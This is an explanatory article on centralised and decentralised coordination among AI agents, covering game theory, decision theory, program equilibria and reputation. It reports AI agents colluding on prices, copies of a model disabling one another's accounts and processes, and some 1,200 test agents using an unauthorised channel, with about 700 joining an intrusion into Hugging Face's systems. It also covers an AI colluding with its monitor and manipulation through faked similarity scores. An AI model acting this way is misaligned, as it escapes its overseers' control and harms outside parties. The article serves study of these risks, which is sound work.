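# Decentralised and centralised mechanisms for coordinating advanced AI agents

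## What coordination requires and who can hold authority

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing and running code, sending messages and making purchases. Coordination among agents means fitting their actions together so that the group achieves results its members could not achieve separately. Economists and political theorists have long studied this problem. It has become a practical one for AI because agents are doing more and more work in shared codebases and markets, where they meet agents that work for someone else, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes.

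Researchers disagree about whether cooperation among capable agents will arise by itself. Some expect it to, because such agents reason alike or because cooperators do better over time. Others think somebody has to secure it, but disagree about whether that should be one body with authority over all the agents or several bodies that check one another.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, generally get the credit for discovering it in 1950, and their colleague Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same terms. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both fare worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

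In abstract terms, each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting means taking the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense. The version used throughout has the following payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one point more by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose defection. On this standard analysis, a cleverer player with a better model of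 its opponent still defects.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. A player that switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting while the other keeps cooperating.

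In an early experiment, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The pair did not settle into unconditional defection, the equilibrium strategy. John Nash commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round, because repeating the game makes it a different game.

With more players, the same structure is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds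 of people cannot get dinner, although every system has met its own objective.

### When interests agree

In some coordination problems, no one has an incentive to defect. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each can keep left or keep right. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents this matching game as the central example in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 theory of convention. The game has two equilibria, both left and both right, and neither driver cares which they reach, so the only difficulty is settling on the same one.

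Agents can usually solve a coordination problem by talking. One agent announces its choice and the others follow, because it has no reason to lie and they have no reason to choose differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement alone achieves nothing, because even if B believes that A will cooperate, B still gains a point by defecting, and so does A.

Agents that share a goal may still fail to coordinate if they cannot communicate. In an experiment for *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow their own local rules competently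 and still be incompatible. It does not estimate how often this happens, because the models are old and the training created the conflict deliberately.

Many situations mix common and opposed interests. For example, two friends want to have dinner together, but each prefers a different restaurant. If they meet, the one who gets their favourite place receives 2 points and the other receives 1. If they miss each other, both receive 0. In the equilibrium where each picks at random in private, they often miss each other, and each can expect only two-thirds of a point. If both watch the same coin and let it choose the restaurant, each can expect one and a half points, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). The coin can't force either friend to comply. Traffic lights work partly in the same way, since a driver who ignores one risks a collision whether or not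 the police are watching.

### Centralised, decentralised and divided

Coordination is centralised when one agent or body assigns tasks, settles conflicts or enforces rules for all the others. It is decentralised when agents work out among themselves how to act together. A classic example, from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without any explicit agreement. Under divided authority, separate bodies hold different powers and can check one another. For example, a court that can strike down a government's order has authority over the government but cannot run it.

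All of these can take the form of an institution, a lasting set of rules and roles that changes what agents can do or gain, whoever the agents are. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, independent of the people who fill them.

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) lists what every large society has to settle: who may propose solutions, who reviews them, who carries them out, and how errors get detected and corrected. The answers show where authority lies. A system is centralised if one agent does all of this for everyone, while authority is divided if different agents hold these jobs and the reviewer can stop the executor.

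Few systems are fully centralised or fully decentralised. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats the two kinds of control as ends of a range and finds that the best point on it depends on the task. For large populations of agents, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests combining the two at different scales. Markets would steer agents where full central coordination is infeasible, and central oversight would remain in place.

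### Communication, authority and values

People who call a system "decentralised" may be referring to who talks to whom, who has authority, or whether the agents share values.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran an experiment that combined decentralised discussion with centralised authority over the result. The company had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings as peers. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

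The reverse arrangement appeared in a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents as competing sellers. After the researchers removed every direct channel between the sellers, the agents used a public listings board they could still see to match prices to the penny. All the information passed through this central board, but each seller set its own price and nobody could overrule its choice.

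Agents can also run on the same model without sharing values or a common aim. In another of the company's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. The copies mistook one another for saboteurs, then disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes. Some models recovered better than others, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

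Agents can also cooperate without caring about each other. Housemates may agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning, which gives even a selfish housemate a reason to tidy up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* calls such mechanisms "morality-agnostic" because they rely on each agent pursuing its own payoff.

Authority can be split between central and decentralised mechanisms. In one proposal, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* sets out for students, governments would issue verifiable identities to AI agents. The agents themselves would handle enforcement by refusing to deal with anyone who lacks an identity or has a record of bad behaviour.

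Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew related distinctions for software in an essay that the US foundation FEE reprinted as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He asks how many physical computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system looks like a single object or many. His example, quoted in The Defiant's *Decentralization Upends Governance*, is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. In his view nobody controls it, but it has "one commonly agreed state" and so is logically centralised. A blockchain's design alone does not determine how widely control of it is dispersed in practice.

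### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and, if so, whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together, like the two driving models. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives only partly overlap reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. This definition is broader than the everyday one, so it includes mutual defection, where both players could have received 2, and the overfishing of a lake without any violence. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

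Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people or agents outside the group. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Investigators later found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude, though the collusion is inferred from prices and nobody observed an agreement.

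In the petrol stations' version of the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting the rival. The sellers would like to reach 2, 2, but their customers, like the prosecutor in Tucker's story, are better off when the sellers stay at 1, 1. A mechanism that reliably gets agents to cooperate will therefore serve a cartel as well as a fishery, unless it distinguishes between them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditing agents one at a time would miss collusion, because agents that each pass an alignment check can still drift into it through their dealings with one another.

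A case from July 2026 went well beyond prices and was impressive purely as coordination. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. Roughly 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests.

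A remedy for one coordination problem can cause another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subordinates of another agent helped make them defer to the group. Anderson warns that competitive training may instead produce exploitation and struggles for power. Better models may not help either. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion may get worse because those problems come from the agents' incentives.

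### Competitive and adversarial pressure

Any arrangement for coordinating agents has to withstand pressure, which can come from two sources. The first is competition, where rewards or selection favour agents that outperform others, regardless of the harm to the group. The phantom bookings in San Francisco are a purely competitive case. They involve no attack, and a reservation system that declined to make them would get fewer seats for its users.

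Adversarial pressure means deliberate attempts, by participants or outsiders, to make the system fail or to take it over. Anthropic tested a mild form in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

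Competitors and saboteurs call for different remedies. A fine large enough to make defection unprofitable should stop a competitor, which is motivated by the payoff. It may not deter a saboteur whose reward comes from elsewhere, so a system also needs ways to check claims and to keep working when some members lie. Both kinds of participant also put pressure on whoever holds authority. Törnberg notes that the bodies that enforce rules can themselves be captured, meaning controlled by those they were meant to restrain.

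### The positions in dispute

One view is that cooperation will emerge without anyone imposing it. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* calls cooperation a "convergent attractor" and defection the pathological exception, and *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) offers more formal support from simulated evolution. A second view is that a single authority must secure cooperation, as the sovereign does in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. Trivedi and colleagues describe and reject the modern version, which holds that one well-aligned system is easier to make safe than a poorly understood crowd of interacting ones. The third view, which Evans and colleagues express as "Power must check power", is that authority is necessary but no single body can be trusted with all of it.

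Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* rejects putting one AI system in charge of everything and proposes expanding voluntary cooperation instead. It does not fit neatly into one group, but it is closer to those who expect order to grow from the agents' own dealings with each other.

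## Cooperation from shared reasoning and shared values

The standard argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma treats the two players' choices as independent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter rejected that assumption in the early 1980s. He argued that two equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. They will then either both cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each, or both defect, for 1 each, so a player who understands this should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

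Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they will make the same choice. In 1983 he tested this by asking 20 friends to choose one action each for a set of prisoner's dilemmas against all the others, and 14 defected. His argument fits two instances of the same AI model better than it fits two friends, because the same network produces both decisions.

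### The dilemma between copies

Decision theorists disagree about how to play against an exact copy of oneself. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause. Its choice doesn't affect the copy's, so it defects, expecting to do one point better than by cooperating. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its action is evidence of. Its choice is strong evidence that the copy will choose the same, so it cooperates, because it expects about 2 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting.

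Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The copy runs the same procedure, so this agent also cooperates. Evidential and functional reasoners can choose differently when another agent's choices correlate with their own for some reason other than a shared procedure, because only the evidential reasoner takes that correlation into account.

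Most agents that meet will not be exact copies. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability q, whichever choice A makes. On the evidential view, A's expected payoffs are:

- from cooperating, 2 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q
- from defecting, 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

A expects more from cooperating than from defecting only if 2q is greater than 3 − 2q, so q must exceed 3/4. At q = 0.9, A expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. At q = 0.6, the two figures are reversed.

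The threshold depends on what B does when it fails to match A. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) start from mutual defection and consider the probability, q, that B switches to cooperation if A does. If B does not switch, it keeps defecting. A therefore gets 1 by defecting and an average of 2q by switching, so switching is better for A when q exceeds 1/2. The threshold falls further as cooperation becomes more valuable. If each player received 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, mutual cooperation would give each player 5 points, and switching would be better for A when q exceeded 20%.

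*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a formal theory of the same idea. Its agents include themselves in the world they predict, so an agent's own plans are evidence about what similar agents will do. Cooperation with a twin can then be an equilibrium.

Sharing a model does not by itself make q high. Kundu and colleagues point out that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they also have the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, which is rare for agents working for different users. A high q does not guarantee cooperation either. Copies that reason causally will all defect, and identical Claude agents have all defected at once.

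### Experiments with copies and near-copies

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar another agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models then played a single round with the payoffs above, ten times at each level. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an older model, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by 60% to 80%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoffs and seldom joint welfare, so they appear to have cooperated for roughly Hofstadter's reasons.

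The other models show how fragile this is. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity and tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

Most models also failed to check whether the percentage meant anything. In some trials, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that this score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A hostile agent could therefore try to get models to cooperate by making up a score.

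Honest similarity scores can also discourage cooperation. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often models agreed on a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, for an average payoff of 1.02. When the same models instead rated how similar they were after reading one another's answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62. They cooperated more because they judged themselves more alike than their answers suggested.

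In another experiment, telling models that they faced themselves sometimes reduced cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player gets 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pot, which the researchers multiply by 1.6 and share out equally. They told some players that they faced "another AI agent" and others that they faced themselves. In the two-player games, the claim that they faced themselves was false, and it shifted contributions by up to about 4 points. Three of the four models tended to give less when told they faced themselves if they had been instructed to favour the common good, and more if they had been instructed to be selfish. Gaps of two to three points appeared in the first round, before players had any history to react to. Rewording the prompts made the effects smaller.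 In a follow-up with four real instances of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when it was instructed to favour the group and knew that the other players were instances of itself.

Thinking alike also makes it harder for agents to act differently when they need to. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models single-round games without communication and told each that its counterparts ran the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models did well when the players had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions, because both copies tended to pick the same one. Two copies with the same information need something like the coin that the two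 friends watched to assign them different actions. Every model knew that it faced itself, so the scores do not show how much that knowledge helped.

### Programs that read each other

An agent does not have to guess how similar another agent is if it can inspect how that agent will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the prisoner's dilemma that works as follows:

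1. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code as its input.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The players receive the usual payoffs for those two actions.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If players A and B both submit it, each gets a payoff of 2. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and defects, so A gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

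A causal decision theorist can accept this argument too, because it relies on A's choice of program causing B's program to cooperate or defect, not on evidential reasoning.

The matching program defects over even trivial differences, such as a renamed variable or an extra space. Programs that two companies wrote separately would almost never match, even if both companies intended to cooperate.

### Cooperation through proof

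Mihály Bárász and colleagues in 2014, and later Andrew Critch and colleagues, replaced comparing code with searching for a proof. Programs of this kind search all proofs up to a maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with them. They cooperate if they find one and defect otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit these programs, because they cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return.

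The outcome is less obvious when two such programs meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Because this condition is circular, one might expect both searches to end without finding a proof and both programs to defect.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that shows otherwise. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement "A and B cooperate with each other".

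1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A's search then finds a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates. B's search finds a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates.
3. P is therefore true. Anyone can check this from the two programs' code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both programs find the proof and both cooperate.

A real program can't search for a proof forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It holds if the limit is high enough.

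A and B do not need to have the same code for this argument to hold. They can have different authors and variable names, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Proof-based cooperation therefore works despite differences that would make exact matching fail.

The proof-seeking program can still defect against a program that would have cooperated with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it is facing one particular enemy, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. The proof-seeking program cooperates only if it can prove that this search will fail, and that proof may be longer than its limit allows. Whether the proof fits within the limit is an open problem in logic.

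### Seeing enough of the other agent

All of this assumes that A can see the code that will actually make B's decision. Language models fit that assumption poorly because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, together with their instructions and tools, while the programs in these theorems are only a few lines long.

Testing a model from outside is a weak substitute for reading it, because B could behave well on every input that A might test and defect on the one that matters. Duclaux and colleagues generalise this problem. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, stable pairs of programs can produce only the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only mutual defection.

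They also simulated partial transparency. Eight programs received imperfect signals about which program they faced, and cooperated if the opponent was likely enough to be a suitable partner. When the programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but the simulation suggests that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation abruptly. Duclaux and colleagues mainly want to prevent this kind of cooperation, because they are concerned about an AI system colluding with another that should be monitoring it.

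Language models can already read short strategic programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

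The researchers then had copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model write game-playing programs that could read each other's code during play. After each ten-round game, the agents saw their opponent's program and could rewrite their own. Their programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simpler programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Any cooperation in this experiment may therefore result as much from repeated play as from being able to read the opponent's code.

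### Many equilibria to choose from

Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out defection. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with full transparency, programs that earned more than average became more common over time. Every population of the eight programs ended up cooperating, as did 97.5% of populations when two more programs were added. Two agents that meet only once don't go through this selection process, so it can't guide them towards cooperation.

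Players can also cooperate on very unequal terms. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a "folk theorem" for program games, which says that conditional programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. If B submits a program that always cooperates, A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. This is B's best reply, since B would get only 1 from mutual defection. But B could have submitted A's program with the roles reversed. If both players submit such programs, both programs defect, because neither always cooperates with the other, and each player gets 1.

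Agents that understand each other perfectly may still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to share the gains. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater intelligence does not remove this problem. Two agents may follow different but reasonable rules for dividing gains, with one favouring the largest total and the other the most equal shares. An agent may refuse offers below its own standard so that others cannot exploit it. Choosing between the rules is another bargaining problem, because each choice favours one side.

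The same article offers some hope that capable agents will reason their way to terms both sides can accept, but finds no guarantee that training will favour such agents. It suggests that developers should agree on compatible rules in advance, because developers know less than their future systems will about who stands to gain from each rule and so have less reason to disagree.

### Why rational agents might fight

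The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states go to war when war destroys things they both value. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 from fighting. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both of them.

One of Fearon's explanations for their failure to agree is that A has private information about its own strength. A cannot prove that it is strong by saying so, because a weak A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Even when A is telling the truth, B may reasonably suspect a bluff and offer too little, which can lead to war.

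Another explanation is that one side cannot commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A is growing stronger and by next year would win a fight with probability 0.9. A could then insist on at least 80, leaving B at most 20, whereas B can expect 30 by fighting today. A might promise to leave B with 40 permanently, but B has no reason to believe A will keep the promise once A is stronger.

Agents that can inspect each other may be able to solve both problems. A could open its records to prove its strength, or show B code that prevents it from reopening the deal. An enforceable agreement could also prevent A from reopening the deal. Inspection does not solve every problem, however. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents may also start with different prior beliefs about each other, so that one considers its own threat credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. This can happen even when both agents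 reason well.

### Commitment races and a partial remedy

The ability to make binding commitments creates its own danger. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve.

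Each driver therefore wants to be the first to commit. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this a commitment race in 2019. An agent in such a race may bind itself before it has thought through the consequences or found out whether the other has already committed. If both commit to going straight, they crash. Better prediction may not help, because an agent that foresees its opponent's stubbornness has a reason to give way, which rewards the opponent for being stubborn.

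Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial remedy that they call a safe Pareto improvement. People who delegate a decision to agents change the agents' instructions so that, however the agents would have played the original game, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off.

Making crashes less severe in chicken can leave both drivers worse off, because it leads them to go straight more often. With the payoffs above, there is an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time and averages a payoff of −0.1. If a crash gives each driver −2 instead of −10, each goes straight half the time in the corresponding equilibrium and averages −0.5.

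In the safe version, the agents choose as they would if a crash still had a payoff of −10. If both go straight, the milder outcome replaces the crash. Both still go straight 1% of the time, but each side's average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.02, and the sides don't have to agree on who should swerve. This works only if each side can verify that the other's agent is following these instructions. The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, although they then have less to lose by disagreeing.

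### Agents that want the same thing

Much of this difficulty disappears if agents have the same goal. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma care only about their combined score. That score is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Two copies of an agent, each told to maximise its own points, do not share a goal in this sense.

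Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, argued in an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that agents with identical values can coordinate without a hierarchy, because they have no reason to lie to each other or to benefit at each other's expense. Dai thought such groups were likely to emerge, since copies of one agent might outcompete less unified rivals, or agents with different values might agree to adopt compromise values. Dai had hoped that decision theory would explain how advanced agents could cooperate without sharing values, but conceded that after many years there was still no good explanation.

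Ngo replied that agents can share values and still not trust each other. His first example was a dictatorship that every citizen hates but nobody dares to resist. Dai objected that those citizens do not share values in the relevant sense, since each would rather that somebody else took the risk. Ngo then gave a better example, in which two agents have exactly the same values but are not sure of it. Suppose A holds resources that would do 10 units of good if A used them. If B used them, they would do 12 units if B shares A's values and none if it does not. A should hand them over only if it is more than 83% sure that B shares its values. If it is less sure, A keeps them, and B may keep its own resources for the same reason.

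Ngo also argued that cooperation can rest on what he called procedural values, such as honesty, which concern how an agent acts rather than what it ultimately wants. For example, sellers in some small towns leave stalls unattended and trust buyers to put money in a box, though the buyers' aims in life may be nothing like their own. Dai thought self-interest explained this well enough, because a thief would risk a good reputation for a cheap item, and expected such habits to matter little when the stakes were high. Ngo answered that upbringing instils honesty in people, much as training instils behaviour in an AI model, and that they do not work it out from their interests.

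There is some evidence of AI agents putting the group first. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational if each wanted only its own success. Shared values could explain this, but so could training that taught the agents to defer to the group.

Training can also remove a disposition to cooperate. In an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot AI model, researchers generated many attempts at a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, scored each attempt against the others, and reinforced those that beat the average. Attempts that defected always did at least as well as the average, so the training favoured defection, even though every attempt would have scored higher if all had cooperated. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say, when asked directly, that causal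 decision theory is correct. The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to produce, and they do not know how strong it would be in the training of commercial models.

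## Cooperation from repeated dealings and selection

Agents that expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate even if they do not reason alike or share values. Each can respond to a defection in later rounds, so an agent that defects now may lose more later than it gains.

### When repetition supports cooperation

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability d that they will play another. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. If A keeps cooperating, its expected total is:

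2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)

If A defects in the first round, it gets 3 at once, and B defects from then on. A's best response is to keep defecting too, for 1 point a round, so its expected total is:

3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good for A as defecting when 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. At d = 0.9, A can expect 20 points from cooperating and 12 from defecting. At d = 0.25, it can expect about 2.7 from cooperating and 3.3 from defecting.

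This argument holds only if the players do not know which round will be the last. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People often cooperate anyway. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues cooperated with each other in 60 of their 100 rounds.

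The grim trigger illustrates the original folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. The theorem allows much the same range of payoffs as the version for programs that read each other, provided players are likely enough to meet again and can see each other's actions.

This result also allows too many equilibria to predict cooperation. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many lopsided arrangements. For example, A might defect in every third round while B always cooperates, which gives A an average payoff of 2.33 per round and B 1.33.

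### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a tournament that tested which strategies do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists submitted 14 programs, which played one another and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After announcing this result, Axelrod held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. He concluded that a good strategy never defects first, retaliates promptly, forgives, and is easy for others to understand.

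Later work qualified these lessons. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, so it won on its total score across many opponents, which depended on which programs entered. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second.

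Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If A defects by accident, B retaliates, A retaliates for that, and the two take turns exploiting each other, averaging 1.5 points instead of 2. In simulated evolution with errors, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in the early 1990s that a version that does not retaliate against every defection could replace tit for tat. Another successful strategy repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

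In a 2004 rerun of the tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Most then gave up points to raise the scores of a few teammates, which took the top three places. A developer that runs many copies of one agent could use the same strategy.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies in this game and found that the models matched, and sometimes beat, the best strategies.

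### Reputation

Agents in a large market may never meet the same partner twice, but cooperating can still benefit them if others hear about it. Biologists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the standard model, in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains an amount b. Donors help only recipients with a good record of helping others. Free riders cannot take over a population of such donors if p × b is greater than c, where p is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record.

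The running example fits this model because cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation if agents know their partners' records more than half the time.

Scoring agents only on whether they helped can leave cooperation vulnerable to free riders. While everybody cooperates, agents that help everyone, including those with bad records, do as well as agents that help selectively. These unconditional helpers can therefore spread, and free riders can then exploit them. More robust systems also consider whom an agent refused to help, so an agent that refuses someone with a bad record keeps its own good reputation. Theorists have identified eight norms of this kind that keep cooperation stable when reputations can only be good or bad.

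All of this assumes that a record stays attached to the agent that earned it. But the owner of a software agent can close its account and open a new one more easily than a person who cheats can change identity. If strangers trust newcomers, an agent that gets a new account after every defection earns 3 points a round, while honest agents earn 2.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that a community can deter agents from cheating and returning under new names by treating newcomers worse than established members. Suppose established agents defect against every newcomer in its first round and expect it to cooperate. An agent that keeps changing its name then gets 0 as a newcomer and 3 when it cheats in the next round, for an average of 1.5, so it does better to keep its name and get 2. Honest newcomers also get 0 in their first round, but Friedman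 and Resnick proved that no arrangement can do much better while new names are free.

Reputations are also less reliable when agents can be copied or replaced. An owner can attach a good record to a thousand copies that did nothing to earn it, or replace the model behind a trusted name overnight. Copies can vouch for one another, much as one person with many false identities can swing an online vote.

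### Replicator dynamics

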